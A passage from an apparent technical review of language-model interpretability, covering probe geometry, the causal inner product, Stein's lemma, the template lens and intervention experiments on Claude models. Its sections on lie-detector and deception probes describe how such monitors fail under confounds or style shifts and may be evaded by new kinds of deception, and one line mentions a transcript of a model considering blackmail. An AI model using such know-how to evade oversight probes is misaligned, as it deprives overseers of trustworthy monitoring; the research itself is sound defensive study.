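Angles in the residual stream are therefore a real property of the model, but the ordinary dot product isn't necessarily the right way to convert between written and read directions.

### A worked example

Suppose an activation has two entries:

h = (c + n + e₁, n + e₂)

Here c is the concept, which is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The disturbance n affects both entries and has mean zero and variance 1, and e₁ and e₂ are small independent errors, each with variance 0.1. All the noise is Gaussian.

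The average activation is (1, 0) when c = 1 and (−1, 0) when c = −1, so the difference of means is (2, 0). Changing c from −1 to 1 adds exactly this vector to the activation. But the first entry is a noisy measure of c because it includes n. Although the second entry does not depend on c, it helps to measure c because it shows how much of the first entry is due to n.

The best linear probe takes this into account by multiplying the difference of means by the inverse of the noise covariance, an operation called whitening. The noise has variance 1.1 in each entry and covariance 1 between them, so the probe's weight vector is

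Σ⁻¹(2, 0) ∝ (1.1, −1)

Suppose the rest of the network computes h₁ − h₂, which cancels n and leaves c + e₁ − e₂. The gradient is (1, −1), less than 3 degrees from the probe and 45 degrees from the difference of means. If the network instead uses only h₂, the gradient is (0, 1).

| Direction | Vector | Angle from the difference of means | Accuracy in reading c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | (2, 0) | 0° | 83% |
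| Best linear probe | (1.1, −1) | 42° | 98.9% |
| Gradient of h₁ − h₂ | (1, −1) | 45° | 98.7% |
| Gradient of h₂ | (0, 1) | 90° | 50% |

The probe doesn't depend on which of these outputs the network computes. In the network that reads only h₂, an observer can still decode c with about 99% accuracy, although c doesn't affect the output.

The dot product of the written direction and the gradient separates the two networks correctly. When the output is h₁ − h₂, the product is (2, 0)·(1, −1) = 2, which is how much the output rises when c changes from −1 to 1. When the output is h₂, the product is 0. The product is the same in every basis. So to tell whether a concept affects the output, the angle between the two vectors matters less than their dot product, and computing it requires both vectors.

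Steering with the probe vector could lead a researcher to conclude wrongly that the second network uses c. Adding (1.1, −1) to the activation changes the network's output because it lowers h₂ by 1, but c never affects h₂. Adding the difference of means would correctly leave the output unchanged.

All three directions coincide under special conditions. If we remove n, the remaining noise is equal in every direction, so whitening doesn't change the direction and the best probe lies along (1, 0). A network that uses c and reads it as accurately as possible would then also have its gradient along (1, 0). With n present, the gradient of a network that reads c well must point in a different direction from the difference of means, because the network has to subtract n.

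The covariance of the activations can also be used to convert a gradient into an activation direction. When the variation in c is included, the covariance matrix has rows (2.1, 1) and (1, 1.1). Multiplying the gradient (1, −1) by this matrix gives (1.1, −0.1), which is within about 5 degrees of the difference of means. For the network that reads only h₂, the same conversion gives (1, 1.1), close to the direction (1, 1) in which the model writes n. This correctly identifies n as the main thing the second network reads.

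Murphy and Brostow use this covariance to compare read directions in a way that doesn't depend on the basis. Their measure replaces the ordinary dot product of two J-lens vectors by

vₛᵀ Σ vₜ

which is the covariance between the two readings over real text. In the example, the gradients (1, −1) and (0, 1) are 135 degrees apart by the ordinary measure, but the correlation between the two outputs is only −0.09.

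### The causal inner product

Another proposal defines the inner product using the model's vocabulary. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, study the last step of a language model, where the probability of a word y after a text x is proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)). The vector λ(x) is the final activation, which they call the embedding of the text, and γ(y) is the word's unembedding row.

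They give each concept two directions. For the change from male to female, the unembedding representation is the direction shared by differences such as γ("queen") − γ("king") and γ("woman") − γ("man"). It is a read direction, since the log-odds of "queen" against "king" are the dot product of λ with γ("queen") − γ("king"). The embedding representation is the direction shared by changes between texts such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England," provided that only this concept changes. It is a written direction, and adding it to λ steers the model.

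A good steering vector must be perpendicular to the read direction of every concept it should not change. Suppose the model reads male-to-female along (1, 0) and English-to-French along (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) makes the next word more likely to be feminine, but also more likely to be French. Adding (1, −1) raises the first reading by 1 and leaves the second unchanged.

Training alone doesn't determine how to get from (1, 0) to (1, −1), because the training objective depends only on the products λ·γ and so is the same in every basis. Park, Choe and Veitch therefore add the requirement that concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's gender and its language, have perpendicular read directions. An inner product aᵀAb with this property is a causal inner product. In the example, the matrix A with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2) makes (1, 0) and (1, 1) perpendicular. Multiplying (1, 0) by A gives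 (1, −1), the right steering vector. They prove that multiplying a read direction by A gives the steering vector in general, given enough independent concepts.

To estimate A, they assume that learning whether a randomly chosen vocabulary word is French tells us little about its gender. The matrix they use is the inverse covariance of the unembedding rows, with every word counted equally:

steering vector = Cov(γ)⁻¹ × read direction

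The assumptions leave one free number per dimension. The paper sets all of these numbers to 1 and acknowledges that it has no principle for this choice.

In LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters, 26 of the 27 concepts tested had a consistent direction among the unembedding rows. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. In the reported examples, steering worked as the theory predicts. After "Long live the", the model's most likely next word was "king". Adding the male-to-female vector made it "queen", and adding more of it removed "king" from the top five. The same vector did not change the log-odds of "King" against "king".

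The evidence from perpendicularity is weaker. The post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* repeated a related experiment by the same group with categories that should not have been perpendicular. Words for joy came out roughly perpendicular to sadness, though one would expect them to point in opposite directions. So did categories of random words such as "toaster", "penguin" and "cactus", and concepts in an untrained unembedding matrix. Whitening pushes the vocabulary vectors towards being perpendicular, and random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway, so the result is weak evidence about what the model has learned.

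This criticism doesn't affect the steering results, which rely on changes in the output. An inner product is still needed, though there is now less reason to prefer this one. The post also notes that the method defines concepts by pairs of single-token words, which are hard to find for sycophancy or truthfulness. Other researchers still build on the idea. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the causal inner product to put texts and tokens in one shared space.

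The three inventors of the causal inner product have since criticised it. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, point out that stable log-odds between two words don't guarantee stable probabilities. A push might keep the odds of "King" against "king" fixed while most of the probability of both shifts to an unrelated word. They also describe adding a probe vector to an activation as a "type mismatch", because the probe vector is a read direction and the activation is not.

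Their alternative, dual steering, recalculates the conversion at every step. For a probe vector β, each small step Δλ solves

Cov(γ | λ) Δλ = εβ

This resembles the 2023 formula, but the covariance now weights each word by its current probability. The method is meant to find the final activation with a given probe score whose output distribution is closest to the original in KL divergence. When the model is almost certain of the next word, the covariance is close to zero in most directions and the equation may have no solution, so in practice the method adds a small multiple of the identity matrix to the covariance.

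In a test on Gemma-3-4B with a text ending "what it costs US taxpayers to build and", ordinary steering towards third-person verbs moved much of the probability to the unrelated word "to" at intermediate strengths. Dual steering moved probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". Ordinary steering often did better when the vector was a difference of mean activations, as we would expect if that vector is already a written direction. Even then, ordinary steering could change the ranking of unrelated words more than dual steering did.

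Both methods apply to the last layer, where the unembedding rows show exactly how the model reads an activation. In a middle layer, the read directions depend on all the later layers, and researchers have to estimate them.

### Stein's lemma

Under some conditions, one can calculate an average gradient from activations and outputs without taking any derivatives. Stein's lemma, a result from statistics, states that if x is Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, and g is a differentiable function, then

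E[∇g(x)] = Σ⁻¹ E[g(x)(x − μ)]

where E means the average over x. The left side is the average gradient. The right side is the covariance between the output and the activation, whitened as in the probe.

In one dimension, the lemma follows from the slope of the bell curve p(x), which at each point x is −(x − μ)/σ² times the curve's height. Integration by parts turns the average of g′ into minus the integral of g(x)p′(x), and substituting the slope gives the average of g(x)(x − μ)/σ².

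The lemma leads back to differences of means. Let g(x) be the probability that the next word is w, and let μ_w be the average activation when each activation counts in proportion to that probability. Then E[g(x)(x − μ)] equals the overall probability of w times (μ_w − μ), so

average gradient ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ_w − μ)

For Gaussian activations, the two definitions therefore give the same direction, a whitened difference of means, provided the groups come from the model's output rather than from a label the researcher supplies. In the worked example, grouping activations by the label c gives (1.1, −1) whatever the network computes. Using the output h₂ on the right side of the lemma gives the correct gradient, (0, 1).

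Real activations are not Gaussian, and the lemma can fail completely for other distributions. Suppose x is always 1 or −1, with equal probability, and g is a smooth step that is 0 around −1, rises in the middle, and is 1 around 1. The gradient is zero at both values of x, so its average is zero, but the right side of the lemma gives 0.5. The input fully determines the output, even though a small change to the input has no effect. The weekday representations in Llama-3.1-8B are somewhat similar, because each day is surrounded by a region where small changes have little effect.

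The lemma also requires the output to depend on x alone. A language model can store the same information at several token positions, while x is the activation at only one of them. If later layers use the copy at a different position, the gradient with respect to x is zero, but x still correlates with the output, so the right side is not zero.

### The template lens

Gurnee and colleagues use this argument to motivate the template lens, an extension of the J-lens to words of more than one token. They took a list of about 12,700 common words and asked Claude to write short passages for each, ending just before the word would naturally appear. For each word w, they averaged the residual stream at the last position of its passages to get μ_w, and then calculated the word's template:

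t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_w − μ)

The mean μ and covariance Σ come from the same set of passages, and the small term λI keeps the inverse stable. The calculation uses no gradients. Apart from the conditions of the lemma, it differs from the J-lens in that each passage leads directly to the word, while the J-lens also counts effects on later tokens.

The template lens shows whole concepts that the J-lens can show only in fragments. On a transcript in which the model considers blackmail, the template lens showed "blackmail" instead of "black". On a question whose hidden intermediate step was photosynthesis, the J-lens showed only "phot".

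Swapping templates can also change a model's answer. When Gurnee and colleagues asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* and *The Nutcracker*, the model answered "Russian". Swapping the Tchaikovsky template with the Beethoven template changed the answer to "German", and the reverse swap worked on a question about Beethoven. Swapping the J-lens vectors of the names' first tokens, "tch" and "beeth", produced neither result.

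They then compared the lenses on 126 questions whose hidden concepts were one to four tokens long. The J-lens often placed single-token concepts in its top ten, but it did much worse as concepts got longer. Averaging its scores over a word's tokens didn't help. The template lens did about equally well at every length. The pattern was the same for 112 swaps.

Neither method was clearly better on single-token concepts, where both apply. The template lens did slightly worse at reading and modestly better at swapping on these questions. On a separate set of 50 single-token concepts, it did modestly better at reading and worse at swapping. One would expect such similar scores if the lemma held approximately, but different vectors can also produce them, since two directions can both rank "Mars" highly and still respond differently to everything else in the activation.

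Like the tuned lens, the template lens relies on correlations with the upcoming word, and it sometimes skips to the answer in early layers. The J-lens largely avoids this problem. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that adding causal measurements would help, which would make the template lens more like the J-lens.

Some of the template lens's other readings are also unreliable. Even at the final layer, its top ten words included the word the model produced next only 67% of the time, in a test restricted to words on its list. A few words ranked highly on many transcripts where they seemed irrelevant, and the researchers removed them from the list. Each new word also takes a few hundred runs of the model, so gradients still require less compute to cover a whole vocabulary of single tokens.

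## What linear separability shows about a representation

In the earlier example where the network read only h₂, a probe decoded the concept c with about 99% accuracy although c had no effect on the output. Researchers often report such a result by saying that the model "linearly represents" c. That phrase can mean any of four things, each harder to establish than the one before:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
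|---|---|
| Some hyperplane divides the training examples | A perfect fit to those examples |
| The probe works on new examples of the same kind | Accuracy on held-out examples, compared with a control |
| The probe works in new settings | Accuracy on other data, where properties that went together in training come apart |
| The model uses the direction | A change in the output when someone alters the activation along it |

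### How many labellings a hyperplane can separate

A perfect fit to the training examples may mean nothing. Take N points in d dimensions and label each one + or − by tossing a coin. Cover's counting theorem, named after Thomas Cover's paper of 1965, gives the number of labellings that some hyperplane through the origin can separate:

S(N, d) = 2 × the sum of (N−1 choose k) for k from 0 to d−1

The points must be in general position, which means that any d or fewer of them are linearly independent. For four points in a plane, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 linearly separable labellings out of 16 possible ones. We can check this by rotating a line around the origin. In a full turn, it passes over each point twice, and each of these eight crossings changes one label.

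Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, proves the formula by adding one point at a time. Every separable labelling of the old points extends to the new point in at least one way. It extends in both ways if some separating hyperplane passes through the new point, because a slight tilt then puts the point on either side. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point removes one dimension of freedom, so

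S(N+1, d) = S(N, d) + S(N, d−1)

A fifth point in the plane adds S(4, 1) = 2 labellings, for a total of 10. Cover and Efron credit Steiner with proving the two- and three-dimensional cases of the geometric result in 1826.

In a residual stream with 4,096 entries, hyperplanes can separate every labelling of 4,096 points and exactly half the labellings of 8,192. The separable share falls abruptly, from about 98% at 8,000 points to about 1% at 8,400. So a researcher who labels 1,000 texts by tossing a coin should expect to find a probe that fits those labels perfectly.

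With 20,000 texts, a perfect fit could hardly be an accident, but it may still leave the hyperplane loosely determined. For random separable labellings, the recursion gives the chance that the old points leave a new point's label undetermined as S(N, d−1)/S(N, d). This chance is 2/8 for four points in the plane and still about 11% for 40,960 points in 4,096 dimensions.

Real activations are less spread out than the theorem assumes. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports data with fewer than 100 effective dimensions in a space of 8,192. A probe confined to 100 dimensions could fit only half the possible labellings of 200 points, so a good fit to a few thousand examples would be meaningful. But an unconstrained probe can also use the thousands of directions along which the activations barely vary.

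### Seven days in one plane

Counting successful probes doesn't give the number of features either. The seven weekdays described earlier lie on a circle in a single plane, and a straight line can separate any one day from the other six. A researcher could therefore train seven perfect probes and report seven features, even though five of the probes' directions are linear combinations of any two.

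Many more probes would work, because a line can separate any run of neighbouring days, such as Saturday and Sunday, from the rest. No line can separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other days. A line with an offset has as many free parameters as a plane through the origin in three dimensions, so Cover's formula gives 2 × (1 + 6 + 15) = 44 separable labellings out of 128. Two of these put all the days on one side. The other 42 come in pairs that differ only in which side is +, which leaves 21 distinct perfect probes in two dimensions.

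Any number of points can be arranged in a plane so that a line can separate each one from the rest, but noise limits the number in practice. If 365 dates are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, a line can separate any one date from the others, but it has to fit into a gap about 0.00015 wide. To find out how many dimensions a group of probes share, a researcher can remove directions from the representation until the probes fail. Removing the plane that contains the weekdays would make all 21 weekday probes fail at once.

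### Storing a feature and reading it

A perfect probe may also point nowhere near the vector that adds the feature to the activation. Garg and colleagues prove that the two can be almost perpendicular. A version of their construction fits in four dimensions:

| | Vector that adds it | Vector that reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | (1, 0, 3, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 3) |
| Feature 2 | (0, 1, 3, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 3) |

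Each reading vector has a dot product of 1 with the vector that adds its own feature and 0 with the vector that adds the other, so both probes are exact. Yet feature 1's reading vector is about 84 degrees from the vector that adds it, while the vectors that add the two features are only 26 degrees apart. Someone who looked only at cosines might conclude that the probes had failed to find their features and that the two features were nearly the same. The construction needs long vectors, because if all the vectors had length close to 1, each feature's reading and adding directions would have to be close to each other.

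Garg and colleagues' limit on how many features linear probes can read also holds when a probe only has to detect whether a feature is present. A non-linear decoder can recover more features than this limit allows, so a failed linear probe is weak evidence that the information is missing.

*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) also distinguishes how well any linear probe could read a feature from how well the network's later layers actually read it. When a network continues training on new tasks, an old feature's vector can move without the later layers adapting. The network may then lose a skill even though a newly trained probe can still find the feature. A linear readout can be perfect even when a feature's vector isn't perpendicular to all the others, as the two overlapping features in the table show, so the paper is too strict in requiring perpendicular vectors.

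### Control tasks

A probe that fits labels assigned by coin tosses will fail on held-out examples, because it can't predict new tosses. But a probe can still do well on held-out examples by learning the task itself. For example, a probe for parts of speech might recognise the word "dog" in the activation and memorise that it is a noun, even if the model has no representation of nouns.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured the selectivity of probes on ELMo, a language model that predates today's transformers. Selectivity is accuracy on real part-of-speech tags minus accuracy on random ones. They created the random tags by drawing one of 45 for each word in the vocabulary, so that "dog" might always count as an adverb. A probe can learn these tags only by identifying the word and memorising its tag.

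| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large non-linear probe was a tenth of a point more accurate than the linear probe on the real tags but far better at memorising random ones, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Even the linear probe learned most of the random tags. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because word identity is easier to read from the first layer.

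That explanation exposes a weakness in the method, because it means that success on random tags depends partly on the representation as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this objection. Its prompting-based probe got 74% of the random tags right and would have counted as the least selective, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations. A probe that has to memorise the labels needs more bits.

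Researchers now design controls around the shortcut they suspect a probe is using. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer when patched into another run. States from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well using position alone. The control shuffles the labels among states at the same position.

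Each score in that experiment is an AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. All 50 probes scored higher than their controls, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

The gap between real and control probes can be much wider on artificial tasks. For models that track whether a count is odd or even, *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports that real probes reached at least 99.97% accuracy while control probes stayed at 50%.

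### Untrained networks

A network with random weights provides another control, since it can't have learned any concepts. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, used this control with LSTMs, the recurrent networks that were standard before transformers. They trained probes to predict parts of speech and a finer set of 1,327 grammatical tags. With probes trained on all the labelled sentences, the untrained network scored only 3 points below the best trained network on parts of speech and 8 points below it on the finer tags.

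When the probes were trained on only 1% of the sentences, the untrained network scored lower than every trained one, and even lower than the rule of giving each word its most common tag. The best trained network lost only 2 and 9 points. Zhang and Bowman suspected that a random network preserves the identities of nearby words, and that a probe with enough data can memorize which tags go with them. To test this, they trained probes to name the neighbouring words, and the probes did better on the untrained network than on any trained one.

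Training had therefore made the grammar easier for a probe to read, and the effect is clearest when the probe has few labels to learn from. This is consistent with the lesson of Cover's theorem, because a probe fitted to only a few hundred examples still gives good evidence if it is tested on thousands of new ones. The probes in this experiment had 1,000 hidden units, so linear probes might have shown a larger gap from the start.

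The SAEs trained on a randomised GPT-2 showed that dictionaries need the same control. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) also found that SAEs trained on random and trained Pythia models of many sizes had similar interpretability scores, and often similar reconstruction scores (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*).

### When the setting changes

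Held-out examples usually come from the same source as the training examples and share its accidental correlations. Let t be 1 for a true answer and −1 for a false one, let c be 1 if the answer follows the user's instructions and −1 if it doesn't, and let the activation be (t, 2c). If all the true answers in the training data follow the instructions and none of the false ones do, the difference of means points along (1, 2). Projecting the activation onto this direction gives the score t + 4c, which perfectly separates true from false answers on any held-out part of the same data.

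A true answer that breaks an instruction then scores 1 − 4 = −3, and a false answer that follows one scores −1 + 4 = 3. The probe now ranks every false answer above every true one, so its AUROC is 0. If the training data had contained all four combinations of truth and instruction-following equally often, the difference of means would have pointed along (1, 0), which separates true from false answers in every case.

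Similarly, a lie detector could score well without detecting lies. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 answers to factual questions from three models, each answering either as a normal assistant or as a character such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as a normal assistant. Most of the earlier probes they tested on Llama 3.3 70B had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But all the false answers came with a character's prompt and all the true ones with the assistant's, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt.

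They then placed both answers after the character's prompt. In a separate test, they checked whether the probe tracked truth rather than compliance with instructions. One question asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe had to rank "(13)" as more truthful than "[11]".

| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same prompt | Truth against compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
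| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| 129,776 truthful and dishonest responses in matched contexts | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Simple facts, some with instructions to answer falsely | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The last row is von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. Its perfect score on compliance is unsurprising, because its training data included true answers that broke instructions. Its result with the same prompt is more impressive, because it was not trained on any role-play. The third row shows that more data doesn't help if the data has the wrong correlations. An AUROC of 0.032 means that the activations separate the two kinds of answer almost perfectly, but the probe ranks them in reverse.

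Some confounds remain unidentified. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect in the compliance test and two similar tests, but its AUROC with the same prompt was 0.171.

Ying and colleagues found a similar pattern across kinds of truth. On Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any one of five kinds (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) scored above 0.95 on that kind and worked well on the other four. On sycophantic lies, where the model changes its answer to agree with the user, they scored about 0.55. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each. The earlier failures therefore show that the training data was too narrow for the probes to find a common direction for truth, not that the model lacked one.

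Such tests differ partly in what they count as a lie. Ying and colleagues included a set of examples in which the user asks the model to pretend to be dishonest, and they counted a true statement as the lie because it defies the user's expectation. Under von Klinski and colleagues' definition, the same statement would be honest. A probe that tracks literal truth would therefore pass one test and fail the other, whatever the model represents.

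The angle between two probes can predict whether one will work in the other's setting, if the angle accounts for how the activations vary. Ying and colleagues used a covariance-weighted cosine, similar to the one Murphy and Brostow apply to J-lens vectors. Their measure explained 98% of the variation in AUROC between settings, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. However, computing it requires a probe already trained on the new setting, so it is more useful for explaining a failure than for anticipating one.

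A probe can fail when the style of the text changes. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) studied deception probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes scored above 0.96 on clean benchmarks but became fragile when the text changed, and the problem had seemed worse in larger models. Probes trained on varied styles averaged 0.979 to 0.983 on new styles for both the 4-billion and 27-billion-parameter models, so the apparent effect of size came from the probes' training data.

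Sometimes the model's representation also changes. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes work in which context rotates and rescales the truth direction, so a probe fitted to the original direction fails even though the information is still present. Fine-tuning a model into a chat assistant can have a related effect. In Ying and colleagues' experiments, probes trained on other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of Llama 70B but 0.62 in the chat version.

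### Removing what the probe found

Even if a probe works in every setting, the model may not use the information the probe detects. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this on BERT, an early transformer that predicts words from the text on both sides. They trained a linear probe for a property, projected its directions out of the activations, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until no probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT could still predict words, and compared that with how well it did after they removed the same number of random directions.

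| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could detect both parts of speech and phrase boundaries in BERT's representations. Removing the part-of-speech information greatly reduced BERT's accuracy from its original level of about 94%, but removing the phrase-boundary information did not reduce it. Elazar and colleagues conclude that high probe accuracy doesn't imply that the model uses the information, and *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) repeats the warning for current work.

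The table makes the result for phrase boundaries look clearer than it is, because its figures come from text that included the word BERT had to predict. When that word was hidden, as in BERT's training, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, while removing random directions lowered it by less than half a point. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries a little. The paper also found no correlation between probe accuracy and importance, but it compared only six properties.

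### What it takes to represent something

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three conditions for a language model's activations to represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. Held-out accuracy helps test the first condition, and amnesic probing helps test the second.

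Misrepresentation is the least familiar of these conditions. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) illustrates it with a small network whose task involves judging whether two faces have the same expression. If an internal value that normally tracks sameness takes the value for "same" when the faces differ, we can naturally call this a misrepresentation, and it may help explain the network's wrong answer.

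The same question arises when a lie detector marks the correct answer "(13)" as false. The model may mistakenly represent 13 as the wrong sum, or the direction may correctly represent that the answer broke an instruction. In the terms of the post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, the direction is the vehicle and what it stands for is its content. Training a probe on examples labelled "true" and "false" finds a vehicle, but the labels alone don't establish its content.

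Two papers dispute Harding's list. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that the list ties representation to a particular task, so its explanations generalise less, and rejects the misrepresentation condition. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) considers that condition redundant for beliefs, because testing for use already involves switching an internal truth value and checking whether the model's behaviour gets worse. It adds a uniformity condition, that a model should represent truth in the same way across subjects. Many of the truth probes described above would not have met this condition.

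### What a monitor needs

A monitor, such as the misuse probes in Gemini, only needs the information to be available. The AUROCs of 0.976 under role-play and about 0.98 on unseen styles are evidence that it is.

The operator still can't test every future setting. Ying and colleagues advise training on the most diverse data possible, but warn that new kinds of deception may evade even broadly trained detectors. *The Truth Was Never Gone* also cites evidence that probes can become less reliable when training rewards a model for deception.

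A direction that is good for monitoring a model is not necessarily good for steering it. Ying and colleagues' general truth direction detected truth accurately in all their settings, but steering Llama 8B along it slightly weakened the model's preference for correct answers over incorrect ones. Steering along most of the directions specific to one kind of truth slightly strengthened that preference.

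## Which directions the model uses: intervention experiments

A probe can read information that the model doesn't use, so researchers need interventions to learn which directions it does use. Gurnee and colleagues steered, swapped and ablated J-lens vectors in several Claude models. They found that a small part of a concept's representation, the part in what they call J-space, accounts for most of the influence on the model's reports and on some of its reasoning. They also found tasks in which the model uses the same information without J-space.

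### Splitting a concept's vector

When Sonnet 4.5 thought of a sport, swapping the J-lens vectors for "soccer" and "rugby" changed its answer. Another direction for "rugby" might have worked just as well, so Gurnee and colleagues built a vector for each concept from activations alone. They recorded the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average over 100 other concepts. They then split the result into its J-space part, here built from 16 J-lens vectors, and the remainder.

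The J-space part contained a median of only 6–7% of the vector's variance (squared length). The researchers rescaled every change to the same size and repeated the swap in categories such as languages, countries and animals. They counted a swap as successful if the new item entered the model's five most likely answers. Swaps along the J-space parts succeeded in 59% of trials, swaps along the remainders in 5%, and swaps along pure J-lens vectors in 88%.

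The rescaling favours the J-space part, which has 6.5% of the squared length and therefore about a quarter of the length. Matching it to the remainder stretches it almost fourfold. The experiment shows that J-space directions have far more effect per unit of length, but not what share of the concept's normal effect comes through them.

Another experiment makes it unlikely that the remainder was too weak. The researchers told the model that someone might have planted a thought in its activations, added a concept's vector throughout the user's message, and asked what it detected. When they added the J-lens vector for "lightning", the model reported lightning, and across 100 concepts it named the injected one in most trials. The J-space part worked nearly as well at its best strength as the pure J-lens vectors. The remainder produced few reports even at several times that strength.

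Swapping the remainder succeeded 5% of the time, which could mean that a little of the concept reaches the output without passing through J-space. To check, Gurnee and colleagues repeated those swaps while holding the relevant J-lens coordinates at their original values at every position and layer, and the success rate fell to zero. So even this small effect depended on later layers turning the remainder back into J-space content.

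### Changing a hidden step

A weakness of the naming test is that the researchers add a vector chosen to make "rugby" likely, then count how often "rugby" becomes likely. Two-step questions are a better test because the answer is a different word from the one whose vector is added. When Sonnet 4.5 was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, swapping the "spider" vector for the "ant" vector changed its answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swaps like this made the matching new answer the most likely one in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

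Gurnee and colleagues also split the vectors for the hidden concepts. To get each vector, they averaged the activations over prompts that implied the concept in different ways and asked different things about it, then subtracted the average over all the concepts. The J-space part, now built from 25 J-lens vectors, typically accounted for 10–15% of the variance. The table compares the results on 90 questions with those of the naming test.

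| What the swap changed | Naming an item (new item in top five) | Two-step question (new answer first) |
|---|---|---|
| Pure J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, J-space coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The remainder matters more for reasoning than for naming, since changing it redirected more than a quarter of the answers. But most of that effect disappeared when the J-space coordinates were held fixed. Later layers apparently use the remainder to rebuild the concept in J-space, then compute the answer from it. Since both parts affect the output, a gradient-based definition that counted every direction with some effect would include both.

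The vector for "spider" might already contain some of the vector for "8", in which case swapping "spider" for "ant" would also swap in some of the vector for "6", and the model would need no second step. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by comparing the concept swap with a direct swap of the answers, "8" and "6", at different depths. If the concept swap worked only through a hidden answer, both swaps should take effect in the same layers. On the questions where the swaps succeeded, the concept swap took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier, at a depth where the model was using the concept but had not yet computed the answer.

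The paper's outside reviewer considered a related explanation, that "Paris" might be roughly "France" plus a direction for capital cities. The model could then find "French" and "capital" in parallel and add them. The reviewer thought the difference in timing made this unlikely. However, in the reviewer's replication on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, swapping the answer and swapping the intermediate were about equally effective for some prompts, so the timing result may not hold for every model and question.

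Arithmetic gives clearer evidence of separate steps. To solve (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, a model can compute 21, then 42, then 49. In Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues found that replacing 21 with 63 made the answer 133 (63 × 2 + 7) much more likely, while replacing 42 with 63 made 70 (63 + 7) much more likely. Inserting 63 at different steps gave different answers, so later layers must have operated on it. Replacing the original 4 or 17 had essentially no effect, which suggests that the model does the first addition outside J-space.

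They also changed the intermediate values in Opus 4.5 without using J-lens vectors. They took the average activation over prompts where the intermediate was, say, 25, subtracted the average over prompts where it was 21, and added the difference at one layer at a time. Replacing 21 changed the answer around layer 71, and replacing 42 did so around layer 79, on their scale from 0 to 100. The J-lens first ranks the two numbers highly at these same depths. The reviewer valued this result because an activation-based method led to the same conclusion.

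### One concept in many questions

If "France" is a feature that many parts of the model can use, then replacing it with "China" should change the model's answers to many questions. In one example, the same swap changed the model's answer for the capital to Beijing, the language to Chinese and the continent to Asia. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with four countries, four months, four animals and four number words. They asked four questions per category, such as what a country's capital is, and tested twelve swaps per question, for 192 trials in total.

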